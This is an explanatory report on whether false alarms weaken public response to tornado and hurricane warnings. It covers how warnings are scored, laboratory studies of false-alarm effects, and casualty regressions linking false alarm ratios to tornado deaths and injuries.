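# Do false alarms weaken public response? Field tests in tornado and hurricane warnings

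## How tornado and hurricane warnings are issued and scored

The cry-wolf effect, also called the false alarm effect, is a fall in people's response to warnings caused by earlier false alarms. Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning of a life-threatening danger, and can anyone tell from official records?

US tornado warnings are useful for studying the effect of false alarms, mainly because there are many of them and their accuracy is checked. In *From Vision to Value*, Graham (2026), director of the National Weather Service (NWS), the federal forecasting agency, counted 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025. In a typical year, roughly seven in ten warnings, or slightly more, are not followed by a tornado. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report that many weather safety professionals worry that the public will eventually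 stop taking cover if warnings are too frequent.

The official records cover warnings and tornadoes, but not what people did in response. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, reviewed the agency's tornado work for the Commerce Department's inspector general and found that the Weather Service had no data on how the public responds to its messages. Officials told them that the agency lacked the staff and resources to measure this formally. Any test of the cry-wolf effect therefore has to combine the official scores with other evidence of public behavior, such as casualty counts or surveys.

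### Who issues the warnings

Tornado alerts come in two main stages. The Storm Prediction Center, a national office of the NWS, issues a tornado watch to tell people to be ready when conditions favour tornadoes over a wide area. A watch typically lasts six to eight hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), and the center aims to issue it at least two hours before the first tornado.

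A tornado warning means "take shelter now". One of 122 local forecast offices issues it once someone has seen a tornado or radar indicates one. The warning gives the area and period it covers, the hazard, and what to do. Forecasters have only minutes to decide. Trainor and colleagues report that they draw on radar, reports from the ground, knowledge of how storms evolve, and sometimes gut instinct. The standard advice is to shelter in place, except for people in cars and mobile homes, who should find somewhere sturdier.

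Warnings then reach people through outdoor sirens, television, radio, phone apps, weather radio and Wireless Emergency Alerts sent to phones. Many people also hear from neighbours or relatives. In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the NWS, set a target of under 15 seconds for sending out a warning message.

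For hurricanes, the National Hurricane Center, also part of the NWS, issues watches and warnings for the storm and its surge. State and local officials then decide whether to order evacuations and for which zones. This leaves more room for apparent false alarms, because the storm may turn away, or it may arrive as forecast and still leave a particular evacuated street dry.

### How long people have, and what responding costs

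Lead time is the time between a warning and the event, and for tornadoes it is short. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) found that lead time for tornadoes warned before touchdown averaged 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011 and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016.

The official lead time is calculated differently. Since October 2007, the NWS has divided each tornado's life into one-minute segments and averaged the lead time over all of them, counting any segment without a warning as zero. A tornado can therefore have a positive lead time even if the warning came after touchdown. Bewley and colleagues give the example of a tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth region in December 2022 that was on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning went out seven minutes after touchdown, so people in its path at the start had no warning. The last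 ten of its 17 segments had lead times of zero to nine minutes, which total 45 minutes and give an official average of 2.65. The goal is an average of at least 13 minutes, and the agency has not met its lead-time goal since fiscal year 2011.

Most tornado warnings now last about 30 minutes, so a household that shelters for a false alarm loses only half an hour and perhaps some sleep. The national total is still large. In *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Sutter and Erickson (2010) estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and valued that time at $2.7 billion a year. That is a little under an hour per American per year, at about $11.50 an hour.

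People may have a day or two to decide whether to evacuate from a hurricane, and those who leave can be away for days, paying for fuel and lodging and losing wages. A false alarm that disruptive might weaken the next response more than one that sends people to a basement for half an hour. But people also have time to watch the forecasts, ask the neighbours and reconsider, so they need not rely as much on their memory of the last warning. It isn't clear which of these matters more, and a finding about tornadoes may not apply to hurricanes.

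### Hits, misses and false alarms

The NWS scores tornado warnings by whether a forecaster issued a warning and whether a tornado occurred, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | All clear |

Two official measures come out of this table. The false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of warnings that no tornado confirmed:

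FAR = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

The probability of detection (POD) is the share of tornadoes that had a warning:

POD = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Suppose an office issues 100 warnings in a few years. Tornadoes confirm 25 of them, one tornado each, and another 10 tornadoes strike without a warning. The FAR is 75 ÷ 100, or 75%. The POD is 25 ÷ 35, or 71%. These are close to the real national figures. (The official POD is a little more complicated, since it too now works by one-minute segments, and a tornado can count as partly warned.)

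The FAR is easy to confuse with the false alarm *rate*, which is the share of tornado-free periods for which forecasters issued a warning.

False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + all clears)

Calculating the false alarm rate requires the number of times forecasters correctly issued no warning, which nobody has. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, points out that the possible "no" forecasts are so numerous that one has to invent some condition to limit them. Brooks and Correia assume that tornadoes occur in a tenth of the situations in which a forecaster seriously considers a warning. With 35 tornadoes, that makes 350 situations, 315 of them without a tornado, so 75 false alarms give a false alarm rate of 75 ÷ 315, or 24%. They think the true share is unlikely to be as low as a twentieth or as high as a fifth, which would give false alarm rates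 of 11% and 54%. The FAR is 75% whichever share is used.

A false alarm ratio (FAR) of 75% means that, going by the record, a warning someone has just received has a one in four chance of verifying. It does not mean that forecasters warn on three quarters of harmless storms, which would be a false alarm rate of 75%. The ratio is more relevant to the cry-wolf effect, since people experience the warnings they get and mostly never think about the ones they didn't. Researchers are careless with the two names. For example, Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, write "false alarm rate" for the ratio.

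### The national record

Barnes and colleagues put the national FAR for tornado warnings in 2003 at 76%. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) also lists 76% for fiscal year 2003, followed by 74% for 2004 and 77% for 2005. Brooks and Correia put it near 75% from 2008 to 2011, and Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that it had been 74% over the previous five years.

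In the newest official statement, which is less precise, Bewley and colleagues report that the current goal is a FAR of at most 71% and that the NWS met its false alarm goal in nine of the 12 fiscal years from 2011 to 2022. *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance*, a summary published by their institute, IDA, in December 2025, repeats this count and adds no later years. If the FAR in 2025 was around 70%, about 2,100 of that year's 3,014 warnings were false alarms.

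Forecasters became far better at catching tornadoes over these decades. Brooks and Correia calculate that 26% of tornadoes had a warning before touchdown in 1986, and 70% in 2011. The FAR fell only slowly over the same period, partly because it depends on how much evidence forecasters require before warning, as well as on their skill. If they require stronger evidence, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. This is a poor trade, since Brooks and Correia estimate that with the FAR near 75%, lowering it by one percentage point lowers the POD by about two. Forecasters seem to have made that trade in 2012, when they raised their threshold for warning.

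The National Weather Service has been fairly open about accepting more false alarms in exchange for better detection. It missed its FAR goals of 70% in 2004 and 73% in 2005, then set a goal of 75% for 2006. To explain the 2005 result, the agency wrote that better detection brings more false alarms with current technology, and that emergency managers and the media had called a higher FAR "tolerable" in surveys if it came with longer lead times and better accuracy. Those are the views of professionals who handle warnings, so they are weak evidence of how a family would respond to a warning in the middle of the night.

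A cry-wolf effect is hard to detect from the national false alarm ratio (FAR) because it barely changes, but differences between places are more promising. Bewley and colleagues found that the FAR varied considerably between local offices from 2017 to 2022, even where tornadoes were about equally common. They could not identify the cause, but suggested that forecasters' experience, training and staffing might play a part. If false alarms make people indifferent to warnings, those served by the offices with the highest ratios should respond least.

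### From counties to storms

Before October 1, 2007, a tornado warning covered whole counties. A county is much larger than the strip of ground that a tornado damages, so most people under a warning were a safe distance from the storm. Since that date, forecasters have drawn a shape on the map around the storm's likely track, and only the people inside it are under the warning. The NWS calls these storm-based warnings.

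Sutter and Erickson expected the change to cut the area under warning by 70% to 75%, and to spare Americans more than 160 million person-hours under warnings each year, worth $1.9 billion. Because many people don't respond to warnings, they put the saving in time actually spent sheltering at only 66 million person-hours, worth $750 million. That implies people sheltered for roughly 40% of the time they spent under warnings. This estimate rests on assumptions about response, but response was far from complete to begin with, whatever the cause.

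Brooks and Correia found no significant change in performance when storm-based warnings replaced county warnings in 2007. The switch could have raised the FAR, because a tornado anywhere in the county could confirm a county warning, while a storm-based warning needs a tornado inside a much smaller area.

The 2007 change made a large difference to households, however. If an office issues as many warnings as before, with the same share of them false, but each covers about a quarter of the old area, the average household gets about a quarter as many false alarms. The FAR, the official measure, stays the same because it captures only the proportion of warnings that are false. The change should therefore have helped a lot if people lose patience because of the number of false alarms, but little if they react to the proportion.

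### Close calls

Barnes and colleagues object to scoring every warning as either a hit or a false alarm. Forecasters get no credit for a close call, when an event narrowly misses the warned place or time or is weaker than forecast. They argue that the official figures therefore misrepresent both the number of real false alarms and the forecasters' ability. They also question the conventional wisdom that false alarms make the public less willing to respond.

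The scoring can count one nearly correct forecast as two errors. If a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area, where no other warning is in force, the warning counts as a false alarm and the tornado counts as a miss. In the example of 100 warnings, suppose that all ten missed tornadoes were close calls of this kind, each just outside a different "false" warning. Counting them as hits would lower the FAR from 75% to 65% and raise the POD from 71% to 100%. This is an extreme case, and the real change would depend on how many false alarms are close calls.

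The cry-wolf effect depends on how a close call looks to people on the ground. Someone who sheltered and then saw wrecked houses in the next town on the news will probably not dismiss the warning as a false alarm, so for such people the official FAR overstates false alarms. The FAR can also understate them. Even a storm-based warning covers far more ground than a tornado does, so most people inside a correct warning see only rain and wind, and some of them may well remember a false alarm even though the NWS scores a hit. Hurricanes raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a storm that comes ashore as forecast still spares much of the coast under warning.

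Trainor and colleagues note that warnings go out through every available channel, but that there is no official or informal mechanism for telling the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why. The NWS does not actively publicise the yearly false alarm ratio (FAR) either, although people who know where to look can find it on a Commerce Department web page. Residents have to judge from what they saw, what local television showed and what their neighbours said, and they do not all mean the same thing by "false alarm". The ratio in an area's official records (the actual FAR) can therefore differ greatly from the ratio its residents believe in (the perceived FAR), and a study of the cry-wolf effect has to choose which to measure.

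## What laboratory experiments predict about false alarms

Laboratory experiments mostly avoid this problem, because the experimenter decides how many alarms will be false and participants usually find out at once whether an alarm was true. All the experiments below found some sign that false alarms weaken response. The size of the effect varied a lot, which matters because an effect too small to change what households do would be a poor reason to issue fewer warnings.

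### Threatened shocks

The founding text on the subject is the 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*, by Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Breznitz threatened participants with painful shocks, then cancelled them, and found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible. In an earlier study, *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for an electric shock they could not avoid, and used heart rate to measure their fear.

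People who fear or trust a warning less may still go to the basement, though, out of habit or because it takes so little effort. Breznitz's later experiments did include protective behavior, but the series is better evidence that a cry-wolf effect exists than of how large it would be in a tornado.

### Probability matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, counted how often people responded to alarms. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required attention and hand control, and interrupted it with alarms from civilian aircraft cockpits. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, for a FAR of 75%, 50% or 25%.

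About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, these students responded to about a quarter of all alarms. The other 10% or so responded to every alarm or to none.

Matching is a poor strategy for being right as often as possible. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true and a student responds to a random quarter of them. The student is right about 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while a student who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. The student who matches also misses three quarters of the real emergencies, which would be disastrous if the alarms were tornado warnings.

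*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that response rates also depended modestly on how critical the alarm was and how hard the main task was. The least reliable alarms had about the same FAR as US tornado warnings, so if households behaved like these students, they would ignore about three warnings in four.

### When responding is worth the cost

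There is another way to respond to unreliable warnings, which is to work out whether responding is worth it. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply a standard rule from the economics of weather forecasting to Aesop's fable. Let C be the cost of acting on a warning, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the chance that the event happens. Acting costs C for certain, and not acting costs p × L on average, so it pays to act when

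p > C ÷ L

For the fable, Roulston and Smith suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 and that a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss, C ÷ L, is then $60 ÷ $600, or 0.1. The villagers should run up the hill if there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, even though nearly nine cries in ten might be false. They suggest that the boy's mistake was to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

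As the FAR rises, someone who follows this rule (a cost-loss chooser) responds to every warning until the chance of the event falls below C ÷ L, and then responds to none.

What forecasters should do depends on which kind of public they have. Roulston and Smith model this by supposing that the share of people who comply, q, depends on the probability w at which forecasters start to warn:

q = w^λ

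Here λ is the strength of the cry-wolf effect. If λ is 0, everyone complies whatever the threshold w, and forecasters should warn when the chance exceeds C ÷ L. If λ is 1, the cost of acting is negligible, and forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the loss avoided is proportional to w × (1 − w²), which is greatest when w is about 58%. So when false alarms strongly reduce compliance, forecasters might do best not to warn about many dangers that are well worth acting on.

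This model assumes a cry-wolf effect, so it can't show that one exists. Roulston and Smith say the real relationship between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood. They find that if confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, even the best choice of threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5%. This may well be true of tornado warnings, since forecasters can seldom be sure of a tornado in advance.

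### The road-salting experiment

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, built these costs and losses into a winter-weather task. Psychology students at the University of Washington each played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, the student saw a low-temperature forecast, taken from real forecasts for Spokane and Yakima, and decided whether to salt the roads.

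Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money. Not salting cost nothing if the temperature stayed above freezing, but $5,000 if it didn't. C ÷ L was therefore 0.2, and the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Students who did well won a few real dollars.

LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives a full account of the experiment. Most students got advice from a computer aid that recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold. LeClerc varied the threshold across groups, which gave them different FARs. Half of the advised groups also saw the chance of freezing, and a control group saw only the temperature forecast. Of 388 students, LeClerc dropped 34 who gave outlying temperature estimates or salted every night, which left 354.

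The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights in every group. The trust and compliance figures below are averages across students who saw the chance of freezing and those who didn't.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights advised | False alarms | FAR | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
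| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares students' decisions with those of the control group, which received no advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference, and 1.16 means students' choices matched the advice 16% more often than the control group's did. The score covers both advice to salt the roads and advice not to.

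Accounts of this experiment differ on whether it found a cry-wolf effect. In the Society for Risk Analysis press release *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn describe a significant effect of moderate size, but they also found no significant gain from lowering the number of false alarms. Both findings are correct because they refer to different comparisons. Raising the FAR from 64% to 68% significantly reduced the compliance score, from 1.16 to 1.05. Lowering it from 64% to 60% made little difference. Among students who had only the advice, the score was 1.11 at 64% and 1.10 at 60%.

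Even the significant drop may reflect good decisions rather than a loss of patience. The aid with the 10% threshold recommended salting on 11 more nights than the aid with the 20% threshold. On all 11, the chance of freezing was below 20% and salting was a waste of money. Students who turned down that advice were right to do so, and the forecast temperature would have given them some idea of which nights these were.

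Trust rose as the FAR fell. But the group with the fewest false alarms had a compliance score of 1.00, meaning that the advice had no net influence on its students. LeClerc suspects that missed freezes were the cause, since the aid failed to recommend salting on 11 of the 18 freezing nights. The National Weather Service faces the same trade-off between false alarms and missed events when it raises its threshold for warning. The result is also a reason to be careful about inferring behavior from surveys of trust.

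Telling students the chance of freezing worked better than changing the threshold. With the threshold at 20%, this information raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991. Following the advice perfectly would have cost $920, so the probabilities removed almost half of the avoidable cost. They may also have raised trust, from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference was only marginally significant.

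This experiment tested FARs only from 53% to 68%, so it doesn't show what happens at 80%. An earlier version of the task suggests that people can quickly abandon even good advice. Following the aid paid off in the long run because salting cost so little compared with the penalty. But almost 60% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed its advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it.

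### A larger online experiment

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) tested a much wider range of reliability on 2,000 UK residents. Participants went through ten imaginary seasons, starting each with 500 points that they would lose if the season turned out to be extreme and they had no protection. They saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and named the most they would pay for protection.

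At the end, the computer picked one season to count and drew a random price for protection. Participants who had offered at least that much bought protection at that price, and the rest went without it. Offers didn't affect the price, so participants had nothing to gain by offering more or less than protection was worth to them. Each point was worth a penny.

For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts and another received forecasts that often overstated the risk. Based on the published frequencies, about 25% of warnings were false in the first group and 58% in the second. Everyone received an accurate forecast in season ten, so any difference between the groups' offers had to come from their experience in the earlier seasons.

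Participants who received a warning in season ten offered an average of 330 points for protection if their earlier forecasts had been accurate, and 305 if they had seen many false alarms. This cry-wolf effect is small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. A risk-neutral person who ignored the stated probability and relied only on how accurate past forecasts had been would have valued protection at about 370 points after accurate forecasts and 210 after the false alarms, a difference of about 160 points. The actual difference of 25 points was less than a sixth of that.

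The likely reason is that people could see the probability. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that offers rose with the stated chance of an extreme season, even among people who had seen many false alarms, and that the stated chance affected offers more than past errors did. Tornado warnings that state no probability may therefore be more prone to a cry-wolf effect than these forecasts were.

The effect also seemed to last. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as those in the last three did, although this comparison was exploratory and not preregistered. A third group, which had many missed alarms, offered 349 points after a warning, more than the group with accurate forecasts.

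### Two predictions for tornado warnings

Probability matching predicts that people in the field will respond to fewer warnings as the FAR increases. If the FAR rises from 60% to 80%, the chance that a warning is true falls from 40% to 20%, and people who strictly match probabilities would respond to 20% of warnings instead of 40%.

Many field studies report such changes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is the new odds divided by the old. Here the odds of responding fall from 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, to 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, so the odds ratio is 0.375. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no change. Readers can compare this figure with the slopes in surveys matched to county records.

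Cost-loss choosers may not change at all, depending on what responding costs them.

| FAR | Chance the warning is true | Strict matcher responds to | Chooser with C ÷ L of 0.05 | Chooser with C ÷ L of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 40% of warnings | All warnings | All warnings |
| 70% | 30% | 30% of warnings | All warnings | All warnings |
| 80% | 20% | 20% of warnings | All warnings | None |

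For most households, C ÷ L is probably tiny. Half an hour in the basement costs about $6 at the hourly value that Sutter and Erickson used. A tornado hits only a small part of the warned area, so suppose that a given house has a one in a hundred chance of being hit when a warning is true. At a FAR of 60%, sheltering is then worth it if it would avoid a loss of more than about $1,400 in a house that is hit. At 80%, the threshold is about $2,900. Both amounts are small compared with the loss from a serious injury. False alarms might matter more to a family in a mobile home, because they may have to drive somewhere sturdier at night with children in the car.

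A gradual fall in response across a population wouldn't prove that anyone was matching. If households' values of C ÷ L were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 40% with values below 0.4 would shelter at a FAR of 60%, and only 20% would shelter at a FAR of 80%. Matching would produce the same percentages, even though every household in this example is weighing costs and losses sensibly. Bliss and colleagues could detect matching because they watched the same person respond to many alarms, which isn't possible in a survey that covers one warning per person.

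### Conditions that daily life may not supply

The students in the road-salting task made 60 decisions in one sitting. Sutter and Erickson estimate that households spend, on average, less than an hour a year under tornado warnings. At that rate, a household would need decades to experience 60 warnings, though those in the most tornado-prone places would need less time. Households would find it hard to match their response to a frequency they have had so little chance to learn.

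Participants in the salting and seasonal experiments also learned for certain what happened each time. After a tornado warning, people may never find out whether a tornado occurred. This could make the cry-wolf effect weaker than in the laboratory if false alarms go unnoticed, or stronger if people mistake correct warnings for false ones.

Finally, participants in the salting and seasonal experiments had a single source of forecasts and no neighbours to ask. Real warnings come through several channels, and people often check one against another before they act. Nautilus reports on Carnation, a small town in Washington State where a dam-failure siren went off falsely eight times in four years. One resident said that if it sounded again, she would wait and try to find out whether it was real. With a tornado warning, checking might take up most of the time people have to act.

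## Casualty records: do tornadoes kill more people where false alarms are common?

Federal records show how many people each tornado kills and injures. If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, a tornado should kill and injure more people in a place where most of the recent warnings were false than the same tornado would elsewhere.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes kill and injure more people where false alarms are more common. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), they estimate that a rise of one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) in the local false alarm ratio (FAR) goes with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also estimate that the fall in the national FAR between 1986 and 2004 reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

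Casualty records count deaths in real tornadoes, whereas nobody's life was at stake in the laboratory experiments. But researchers could watch people respond to alarms in the laboratory, and with casualty records they have to infer how people behaved.

### How the regressions work

The following year, Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, set out their method in detail. They combined the Storm Prediction Center's archive of tornadoes, the Weather Service's records of which warnings came true, and census data on the counties each tornado crossed. This gave them almost 21,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. (The archive has a separate entry for each state, so a tornado that crosses a state line counts as two.)

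Researchers then have to assign each tornado a FAR. Because a false alarm isn't tied to any particular tornado, they must decide which earlier warnings could have influenced the people in the tornado's path. In the 2010 chapter, Sutter and Simmons used all the warnings in the same state over the previous 12 months. For a tornado in Oklahoma on May 3, 1999, for example, the FAR is the share of Oklahoma's warnings since May 1998 that were false.

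They also calculated the FAR for two smaller areas, the territory of the local forecast office and the local television market, over one year and over two. None of these ratios is for a single county. In a slide presentation, *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, Simmons reports that deaths and injuries rose significantly with the FAR under all six definitions they tried.

The number of people a tornado kills is a whole number and nearly always zero, which ordinary regression handles badly. Sutter and Simmons instead used a Poisson regression, which treats the number of deaths as a random draw from a distribution with an average of λ. This average depends on the circumstances of the tornado:

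ln λ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Each x is a circumstance, such as the FAR or the length of the tornado's path, and each β is the strength of its effect. Because of the logarithm, raising x by an amount d multiplies expected deaths by e^(βd). A Poisson model also assumes that the variance of the count equals its average. Injuries varied more than that, so the injury model is a negative binomial, which allows for the extra variation.

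The regression has to separate the effect of the FAR from other factors that affect how many people a tornado kills. An F5 tornado, the highest rating on the Fujita damage scale, is expected to kill about 27,000 times as many people as an otherwise similar F0. A tornado between midnight and 6 a.m. kills nearly 2.5 times as many people as one in the early afternoon, and a February tornado kills more than 14 times as many as a July one.

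Sutter and Simmons controlled for all of these, as well as for weekends, path length and how many minutes of warning people had. They added census data on population density, the share of people in rural areas, income, poverty, age, sex, race, education, commuting time and the share of homes that are mobile homes. They also included a term for each year in the regression to account for nationwide changes such as the arrival of the internet.

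### The size of the effect

In the chapter, the coefficient on the FAR is 0.784 for deaths and 0.702 for injuries. The standard deviation of the state FAR is 0.117, or 11.7 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplies expected deaths by e^(0.784 × 0.117) = 1.10, which is a 10% increase. The same calculation for injuries gives a 9% increase.

Simmons gives the same 10% and 9% in the presentation. Both figures are below the ranges in the 2009 paper, which seem to reflect different ways of defining the FAR. The 2010 chapter's estimates may be smaller because it has more demographic controls than the pair's earlier casualty studies.

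The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures, run from about 1% to 19% for extra deaths and from 2% to 15% for extra injuries. An effect at the bottom of those ranges would hardly matter. Housing matters more, since a rise of one standard deviation in the share of mobile homes is associated with 36% more deaths.

### Working back to behavior

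How many people would have to ignore warnings to produce these extra deaths? Let s be the share of people who shelter when warned, and r the share of their risk that sheltering removes. Expected deaths are then proportional to

1 − r × s

Suppose that 60% of people shelter and that sheltering removes 70% of the risk. Expected deaths are then 58% of what they would be if nobody sheltered (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58). If deaths rise by 12%, that 58% becomes 65%, so the share of people who shelter must have fallen to 50%. If deaths rise by 29%, the share must have fallen to 36%.

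These answers depend heavily on the two assumptions. The table shows what share would still shelter after each rise in deaths.

| Share sheltering at first | Risk that sheltering removes | 10% more deaths | 12% more deaths | 29% more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 52% | 50% | 36% |
| 60% | 90% | 55% | 54% | 45% |
| 60% | 50% | 46% | 43% | 19% |
| 40% | 70% | 30% | 28% | 10% |

The first row is a reasonable guess. It implies that a warning reduces casualties by 42% (0.6 × 0.7), which is within the 23% to 44% reduction in injuries that Sutter and Simmons find, depending on the lead time. But this comparison only tests the product of the two assumptions, and the same reduction could occur if many people sheltered badly or a few sheltered well.

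Probability matching is the habit of responding to alarms about as often as they are true. If the FAR rises by one standard deviation, from 70% to about 82%, strict matchers cut their response from 30% of warnings to 18%, a drop of two fifths. A fall from 60% to 36% is the same proportional drop, so for the highest estimate to be right, households would have to be about as sensitive to false alarms as the undergraduates who heard cockpit alarms in the laboratory. The lower estimates require much less sensitivity, since a fall from 60% to 50% is a drop of only a sixth.

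However, many tornadoes in these years struck without a warning, so ignoring warnings could not have added to those deaths. If half of all deaths came in tornadoes with a warning, the whole 12% rise must have come from that half, where deaths would be up by 24% and the share of people sheltering would be down to 40%. On the same assumption, a 29% rise would leave only 12% sheltering. An ordinary difference in FAR between two places is unlikely to reduce sheltering that much, so the highest estimates probably reflect something else as well.

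The regression in the 2010 chapter estimates a single effect of the false-alarm ratio for all tornadoes, with or without a warning. Researchers could test whether ignored warnings explain this effect by estimating it separately for tornadoes without a warning. It should then be close to zero, because people had no warning to ignore. If it isn't, something other than ignored warnings must explain it.

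If false alarms do lead to more deaths, the cause may be how officials respond to them rather than how the public does. Local emergency managers decide whether to sound the sirens, and *The Tornado Warning Process* (Brotzge and Donner, 2013), a review of research on warnings, lists fear of a public backlash over false alarms among the things that influence them. In a place with many false alarms, some people may die because managers did not sound the siren. More public education about sheltering would do little to fix this cry-wolf effect among officials.

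### A few tornadoes account for most of the deaths

Of the almost 21,000 tornadoes, only 347 killed anyone, and 41 tornadoes with five or more deaths each account for half of all the deaths. Violent tornadoes also tend to come in outbreaks, and two that strike the same state on the same day have practically the same FAR. The comparison of death rates therefore depends on a fairly small number of days with deadly tornadoes.

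The lead-time results in the same regression show how a few storms can skew an estimate. Compared with no warning, a lead time of six to ten minutes is associated with 51% fewer deaths, but a lead time of 16 to 20 minutes is associated with 57% more, a statistically significant increase. Sutter and Simmons think the latter result may be an anomaly, and trace it to a handful of tornadoes that killed many people despite long warnings.

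One of these was the tornado that killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, in 1987. The lead time was 22 minutes, but many residents were watching Spanish-language television networks that did not broadcast the warning. The regression treats them as having had a long warning, though in practice they had none.

If a few storms can make long warnings appear to increase deaths, a few storms in states with high FARs could make false alarms appear to increase them too. The Poisson model is somewhat concerning here because it treats deaths in the same tornado as independent, and in Saragosa they clearly weren't. However, Sutter and Simmons tested whether deaths varied more than the model allows and found that they did not.

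The injury results are a better reason to take the effect seriously. In the data, 1,988 tornadoes injured someone, nearly six times as many as killed someone. The lead-time results for injuries also look sensible, since warnings are associated with fewer injuries at every lead time. The FAR effect on injuries is almost the same size as the effect on deaths and is more statistically significant, so a few freak storms are unlikely to explain it.

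### What else differs where the FAR is high

A bigger worry is that places with a high FAR differ from other places in ways unrelated to trust in warnings. *A 5-yr Climatology of Tornado False Alarms* (Brotzge, Erickson and Brooks, 2011) examined every tornado warning in the continental United States from 2000 to 2004 and found several patterns in where and when false alarms occur.

The FAR depended on the size of the county. It was about 80% in counties smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, regardless of their distance from a radar, partly because warnings in those years covered whole counties and a tornado is more likely to miss a small county than a large one. Two states with identical storms and equally good forecasters could have had different FARs because one had smaller counties. If states with small counties also had fewer basements, for example, deaths caused by poor shelter would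 appear in the regression as an effect of false alarms.

The FAR was also higher at night and in winter, when tornadoes are deadlier. Sutter and Simmons control for the hour and month of each tornado, which should remove most of the resulting bias.

Distance from the radar probably biases the comparison in the other direction. Brotzge and colleagues found significantly lower FARs more than 150 kilometres from a radar. Forecasters see less of each storm at that distance and may be reluctant to warn, so people there would have fewer false alarms but also more tornadoes without a warning. That would make low-FAR places look more dangerous and hide part of any cry-wolf effect.

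The effect of population density is harder to judge. Within 50 kilometres of a radar, the FAR rose with density. Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson suggest in *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes* that forecasters may be quicker to warn about a doubtful storm when it threatens a city. Urban tornadoes also have more people in their path, so imperfect controls for density could create a false link between the FAR and casualties.

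On the other hand, weak tornadoes in empty country often go unconfirmed, and officials then count the warnings for them as false alarms. Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson expect that officials have misclassified some correct warnings this way. That would inflate the FAR in rural areas, where Sutter and Simmons find fewer casualties, and would again hide part of the effect. But inflated rural FARs don't seem to be the main problem, because Brotzge and Donner describe the ratio as very high in densely populated counties and very low in sparsely populated ones. They suggest that forecasters in rural areas get fewer reports from the ground and so are less confident about issuing warnings.

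Simmons and Sutter's main defence is that the result doesn't depend on how they define the FAR. The effect also appears when the FAR covers only the local television market, which is a good answer to anyone who finds a statewide ratio implausible. A family in Amarillo is unlikely to know or care whether a warning in Houston came true, but it may well hear about false alarms in its own television market.

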